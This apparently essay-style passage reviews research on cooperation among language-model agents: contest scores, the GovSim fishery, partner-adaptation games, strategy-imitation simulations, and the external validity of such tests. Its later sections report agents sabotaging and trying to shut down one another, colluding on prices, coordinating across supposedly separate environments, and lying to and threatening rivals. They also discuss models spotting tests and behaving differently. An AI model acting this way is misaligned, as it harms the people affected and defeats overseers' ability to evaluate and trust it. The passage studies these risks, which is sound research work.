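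Smith and colleagues also set a stricter condition than the 2023 organisers: a scenario should let an agent do well if, and only if, it takes opportunities for mutual gain. They did not always follow it, since some test scenarios deliberately included uncooperative partners or chances to exploit irrational ones.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the worst to the best result theoretically possible in a scenario. In one scenario, the average was close to 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than a ready-made baseline called the "rational" agent, and most did about as well or worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation had earlier announced that 15 entries beat the highest baseline. The figure of five comes from a statistical test that allows for differences between scenarios, so it is safer to use.

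Before the contest, the organisers tagged each substrate with the abilities it seemed to need. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where a scenario called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is a form of norm enforcement. Negotiation, coordination and following conventions had similar effects. Fixing the tags in advance is good practice, but five substrates are too few to separate the abilities' effects. Persuasion is listed for every substrate except Haggling, so its apparent effect is hard to distinguish from Haggling being easier.

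Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues accept that the low scores may partly reflect overfitting, which had also been a worry in the 2023 contest. They add that the model sometimes produced meaningless output, and that its limitations often caused agents to get distracted or lose track of their goals. The figure of 0.426 therefore measures how much cooperation 25 teams could get out of one small model from 2024. The frontier models of late 2026 are far better at following a long task, but the contest cannot show whether they would also cooperate better.

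### GovSim, a shared resource in text

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which gives some evidence on that question. It is close to Commons Harvest without the map. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

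With a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each. If each agent takes only 2 tons more, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this fishery and in two other scenarios with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. Of the 45 combinations of model and scenario, 43 ended in collapse. Many models took everything in the first month. The two successes were GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the fishery, where the fish lasted all 12 months. GPT-4's success did not carry over to the pasture, which lasted only two months on average, even though only the wording of the problem was different.

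Among the stronger models, communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent. It also helped to add a line to each agent's memory giving the largest sustainable catch and a warning that stocks would fall if everyone took more. This extended survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind. But with the line, the agents also don't have to calculate the limit themselves, so the improvement need not come from any change in their values.

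van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results and also tested newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. Models trained to reason step by step did better than general-purpose models of similar size, and newer models depended less on being told the limits explicitly. The 2024 collapse rate therefore no longer describes what language models can do.

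However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other at no cost to themselves, but some still held back. Their private reasoning included plans to withhold information as leverage. GPT-4.1-mini rarely reasoned this way and did badly because it was not competent at the task. Agents in text-based tests don't have to navigate, but researchers still have to work out whether an agent that fails to cooperate is unwilling or unable.

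GovSim also mostly lacks Melting Pot's test with strangers, since all five agents normally run on the same model. In one experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer whose only goal was profit to a group of four GPT-4 agents that had already fished together for three months. The newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. This resembles a resident scenario, but the newcomer was also GPT-4, with different instructions.

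### Whether agents adapt to their partners

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested partners much more thoroughly, in a game with no map or conversation. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses all they have left with probability p. Each player keeps 20 units if the group reaches the target by giving equal shares, compared with an average of 40 · (1 − p) if nobody gives anything. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half.

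In groups of a single model, four of the five models tested gave about 20 units each at every level of risk above zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game and looked like an ideal cooperator. Huynh and colleagues then changed the conditions so that giving could not help the player. The table shows the average number of units a player gave in three such conditions. In all three, a player earns the most by giving nothing.

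| Model | With its own copies, no risk | With five partners who give nothing | With five partners who always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

An agent can reasonably give something while it learns what its partners are like. Once the outcome was settled, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave little or nothing, but Qwen and Grok kept giving. The study's title slightly overstates the result, because the type of partner explained most of the variation in what four of the models gave. However, they seldom responded to their partners in the way that would have earned them the most, and they hardly responded to the size of the risk.

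Mixed groups revealed a weakness that did not show up when all the agents were copies of the same model. Six Gemini agents never missed the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually gave its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, and the Gemini agents had not given enough extra to cover the gap. Groups of Claude agents could still reach the target with the same partner because they tended to give slightly more than they needed to. Melting Pot's designers insisted on testing agents with unfamiliar partners to catch failures like the Gemini group's.

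How much blame the agents deserve depends partly on the prompt, which said that the group "must" reach the target but did not state the players' individual goals. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk, though they still gave an equal share when the risk was low. The researchers did not repeat the partner tests with that instruction. They also did not show the agents the running total, so some of the payments into an already full pool may have been arithmetic errors.

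## Whether simple testbeds bear on risks from interacting language-model agents

Researchers study simulated orchards and fisheries partly because they hope to learn how AI agents will behave when they trade, negotiate and share resources on behalf of real people. A test's external validity is the degree to which its results hold in the real settings of interest. A testbed's trained policies, general findings and testing method might each carry over to those settings, but showing this requires different evidence for each.

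A policy trained in Melting Pot does not carry over to real tasks, because it can only turn a small image into a move on a grid. But a language model that plays a fishing game may also be handling a company's orders, so it matters whether its behavior in the game carries over to that work.

A general finding carries over to a new setting if its cause is present there too. For example, some of Melting Pot's trained agents and the group of Gemini agents did worse with unfamiliar partners because they relied on habits that those partners did not share.

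Testing agents with unseen partners is the easiest part of Melting Pot's approach to defend, because a developer can do it in a realistic marketplace simulation without assuming that results from simple games apply there. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing agents against diverse co-players and calls for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

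### The argument for relevance

The claim that the games themselves tell us about real risks rests on three premises:

1. Some risks come from the structure of incentives, whatever the setting looks like.
2. A simple world can reproduce that structure.
3. An agent's behaviour in the simple world reflects dispositions that it keeps elsewhere.

The premise about incentives has a real example. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), citing a March 2025 notice from the hosting service SourceHut, reports that programs collecting training data for language models have overloaded small code-hosting sites and knocked some offline. Each operator wanted the data and the damage was accidental, but their combined traffic resembled a deliberate attack.

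The crawler case is close to Commons Harvest, except that much of the harm from a crashed site falls on its owners and users instead of on the crawlers. Any fast downloading program would do the same damage, so the crawlers need not have been language-model agents. The case is therefore good evidence that incentives can cause harm, but it is no evidence about the dispositions of language models.

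Agents with the same incentives can still behave differently. Emergence AI built a simulated town, Emergence World, and started several populations of ten agents under the same conditions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) recounts that all ten Grok agents died within four days amid extreme violence, while all ten Gemini agents survived. The choice of model seems to have mattered a great deal, although each model had only one run. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town, they found large differences between runs with identical rules.

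Willis and colleagues support the premise about simple worlds with the example of an online service that many AI assistants share. Each assistant can use it heavily or hold back, and if too many use it heavily, it slows down for everyone. Operating the service is easy, so the only difficulty is deciding how much to use it, and a game with two actions can represent that choice. Such a game works less well as a model where agents can sign contracts, build reputations or switch to another service, because any of these can change which action is better for an agent.

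If a simple world reproduces the incentives, it can show that a failure is possible and which rules might prevent it. Predicting what a particular model will do in deployment also requires the premise about dispositions, the hardest of the three premises to defend.

### Four objections

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that toy experiments with current language models cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The foundation co-organised the 2023 Melting Pot contest, so this criticism comes from inside the field. Tilli gives four reasons.

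One difficulty is that the usual games are too simple for their results to generalise, while more complex games make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. This applies to Melting Pot's trained agents as much as to language models. Gridworlds can have both problems at once. Clean Up is far simpler than a real public service, yet a small language model failed at it because it could not find its way to the dirt.

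Tilli also points out that language models are very sensitive to how a problem is worded, and that the classic games were probably in their training data. Neither point applies to agents trained from scratch, which learn only from images and rewards.

Evidence is mixed on whether wording changes how language models behave. In GovSim, GPT-4 preserved the fish but not a pasture with the same mathematics. Willis and colleagues asked three models for strategies, using four different words for each attitude. In a shared-resource game, all three models responded to "collective" with strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) found in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* that rewording their prompts made almost no difference, though their two versions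 differed mainly in style.

Another objection is that current agents do not pursue goals strongly enough. Their cooperation may be falsely reassuring, because an agent that overlooks a chance to exploit others looks the same as one that declines it. This objection does not apply to Melting Pot's trained agents, since they are trained solely to increase their reward.

The objection was reasonable for the language models of 2024 but no longer fits the stronger models of 2026. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four. It sometimes worked out which action was best and then chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". The newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, defected almost every time. Anyone who expected GPT-4o's successors to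 cooperate as often would have been falsely reassured, as Tilli feared.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting instructions for the same codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. In pursuing their goals, the agents tried to shut one another down and sometimes resorted to sabotage.

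Several of the small models that Kumar and colleagues tested contributed 8.7 to 9.8 units a round to a joint fund that needed only 1.25 from each player, yet took almost the maximum from a shared pool in another game. This mix of apparent generosity and greed probably arose because the models hardly distinguished between the two games.

Tilli's remaining objection is that models may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Agents trained from scratch have no concept of a test, but a language model could easily suspect one when a prompt lists the payoffs for cooperating and defecting. Newer models weaken the objection about goals but probably make this problem worse, because a model that is better at pursuing goals is also likely to be better at noticing that the fishery it manages isn't real.

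### Measuring properties instead

Tilli proposes that researchers measure separate properties of agents. Some studies would test how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, as Piatti and colleagues did when they added "what if everybody did that?" reasoning to GovSim. Others would measure how strongly a given agent has the property.

A workshop in 2025 produced the initial list, which Tilli sorts into five groups:

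- basic motives, such as altruism or spite
- understanding of oneself and of others
- communication and commitment, including whether an agent keeps promises at a cost to itself
- behaviour towards norms, including willingness to punish others who break them
- strategic ability, including how easily others can exploit the agent

Researchers can test one property with many different tasks, so that the results depend less on the wording of any single task. They can also make some of the tasks look less like tests, and distinguish what an agent can do from what it tends to do. For example, an agent capable of deception may rarely deceive anyone.

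This plan still uses simulations, as tests of hypotheses. Researchers would measure the agents' properties, predict how a group of such agents will behave, and run the simulation to check the prediction. Tilli admits that the list may omit or misdefine something important, which a failed prediction would help to reveal.

Anderson, who works for the same foundation, gives a reason to make this role large. He argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups, and that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. If he is right, researchers must test whole groups as well as individual agents.

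### What simple games can isolate

Willis and colleagues, including Joel Leibo, lead author of the first Melting Pot paper, treat simplicity as an advantage. They ask a model to describe a strategy in plain language and then turn it into a short program, which plays the game. The program can show the model's intended strategy even if the model itself might have made mistakes tracking the score by the fifteenth round, and a developer can read the program before using it.

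They collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, half of them selfish and half collective, for three games. They then simulated 512 users, each of whom had chosen a model and an attitude. After playing four games, each user compared payoffs with another user picked at random and copied that user's choice with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(their payoff − own payoff))

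Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a more successful one at most 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the results near the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare is total reward, scaled from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible).

| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
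|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 89% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 82% | 91% | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 44% | 81% | 91 | 15 |

Much of this follows from the payoffs. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit adds 2 units to a pot that the whole group shares, so the contributor gets back 2/n units in a group of n, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who do well and attract imitators.

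Selfish strategies take over because of the incentives, so the same thing may well happen in real settings with those incentives, but the takeover reveals little about any particular model. Differences between models appear when all the players use strategies from one model. In the public goods game, groups of selfish Gemini strategies still achieved good welfare, while groups of selfish GPT strategies came close to the worst possible result.

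Willis and colleagues present their findings as indications of risk, not forecasts. Their players are anonymous, cannot talk and have only two actions.

### Comparing rules

Tewolde and colleagues use games to find out which rules help self-interested agents to cooperate. They tried four kinds:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation:** partners change, but players can see a partner's record.
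- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, knowing in advance how it will choose.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can remove a dilemma. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing. If both players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

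In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the payoff after a simulation in which more successful models replace less successful ones.

| Rule | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.23 | not calculated |
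| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of rule can sustain cooperation among rational players, at least when players expect enough further rounds. In the experiment, real models used some of the rules far better than others. Under the reputation rule, they even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

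This use of games does not depend on models being kind, since the researchers told them to pursue their own points. But it assumes that deployed agents will care about the payoffs that a rule changes, and a simulated town run by Hyland-Wood and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. The team punished Grok agents for crimes, and in one study the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, committed at least 86 per cent of the offences, so the result may not hold for other agents. The team also helped design the technical crime-prevention system that it compared with punishment.

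### Whether games predict teamwork

Kumar and colleagues tested directly whether a language model's play in economic games predicts its performance on team projects. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, then used each model to run all four small teams on scientific projects. The teams shared one budget to analyse data, build a model, evaluate it and write a report. There were four kinds of project, including one on detecting faults in industrial sensors. Another language model graded the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

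The table shows how much the grade changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each game behaviour, after allowing for model size, benchmark scores and the other games.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More paid towards preventing a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
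| More withdrawn to do one's part of a joint product | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken from a shared pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| More taken from a shared pool when others can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given to one's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Behaviour in the games helps predict project results, but the table does not show that cooperative models make better teams. Models that gave more to their group wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The two measures of taking from a pool have large and opposite effects on quality. This often happens when two predictors are closely related, so neither number means much on its own.

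Withdrawal for a joint product is the only measure that points in the same direction for all three grades, but it is a poor measure of selfishness because players must withdraw units to do their share of the work. The group does best when each player withdraws 6 of a possible 10 units.

The margins of error are probably also too narrow. Each language model has only one set of game measures, so the 3,473 project conditions provide only 41 independent cases, and the statistical model has no separate term for other differences between the language models.

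A stricter test is to change how agents play and see whether their teamwork also changes. Kumar and colleagues prompted agents to reason about what others think. In the games, the prompt moved play 0.035 closer to the best joint outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the projects, it raised completeness by 0.023, or about a sixth of one of the seven required sections, and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. Both effects are small, so this is weak evidence either way.

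The agents on a project also shared a goal and gained nothing by failing to cooperate. The study therefore tests whether games predict teamwork among copies of one model. It does not show whether games predict how agents treat unfamiliar agents whose interests conflict with their own.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as when competing sellers fix prices.

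Melting Pot's cooking games and the scientific projects test for miscoordination. Clean Up, Commons Harvest, GovSim and the games of Willis and colleagues test for conflict. The overloaded code-hosting sites are a real example of conflict. Hammond and colleagues add that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

The testbeds cover collusion poorly. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that OpenAI agents in supposedly separate environments had coordinated with one another (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The cooperation itself was the harm in this case, yet these agents could have scored highly on a measure that rises as more agents cooperate. They could also have scored highly on Melting Pot's main measure,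 which rewarded focal agents for acting together against an outsider. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their own results could help agents collude.

Simple simulations can still reveal collusion if they include someone it harms. *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade-press article, describes a simulated market in which Anthropic told agents to maximise their individual profits. Agents with a private channel immediately agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed the channel, the agents matched prices through the public listings. Designers could test for collusion in Melting Pot by building a scenario in which the bots play the customers, because it already records the bots' returns.

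Covering all three failures matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. Anderson argues that training agents to work together may make them more likely to collude. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation, and also gave it some business training, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model. A developer who improves agents using only tests for conflict could therefore make collusion more likely without the scores getting worse.
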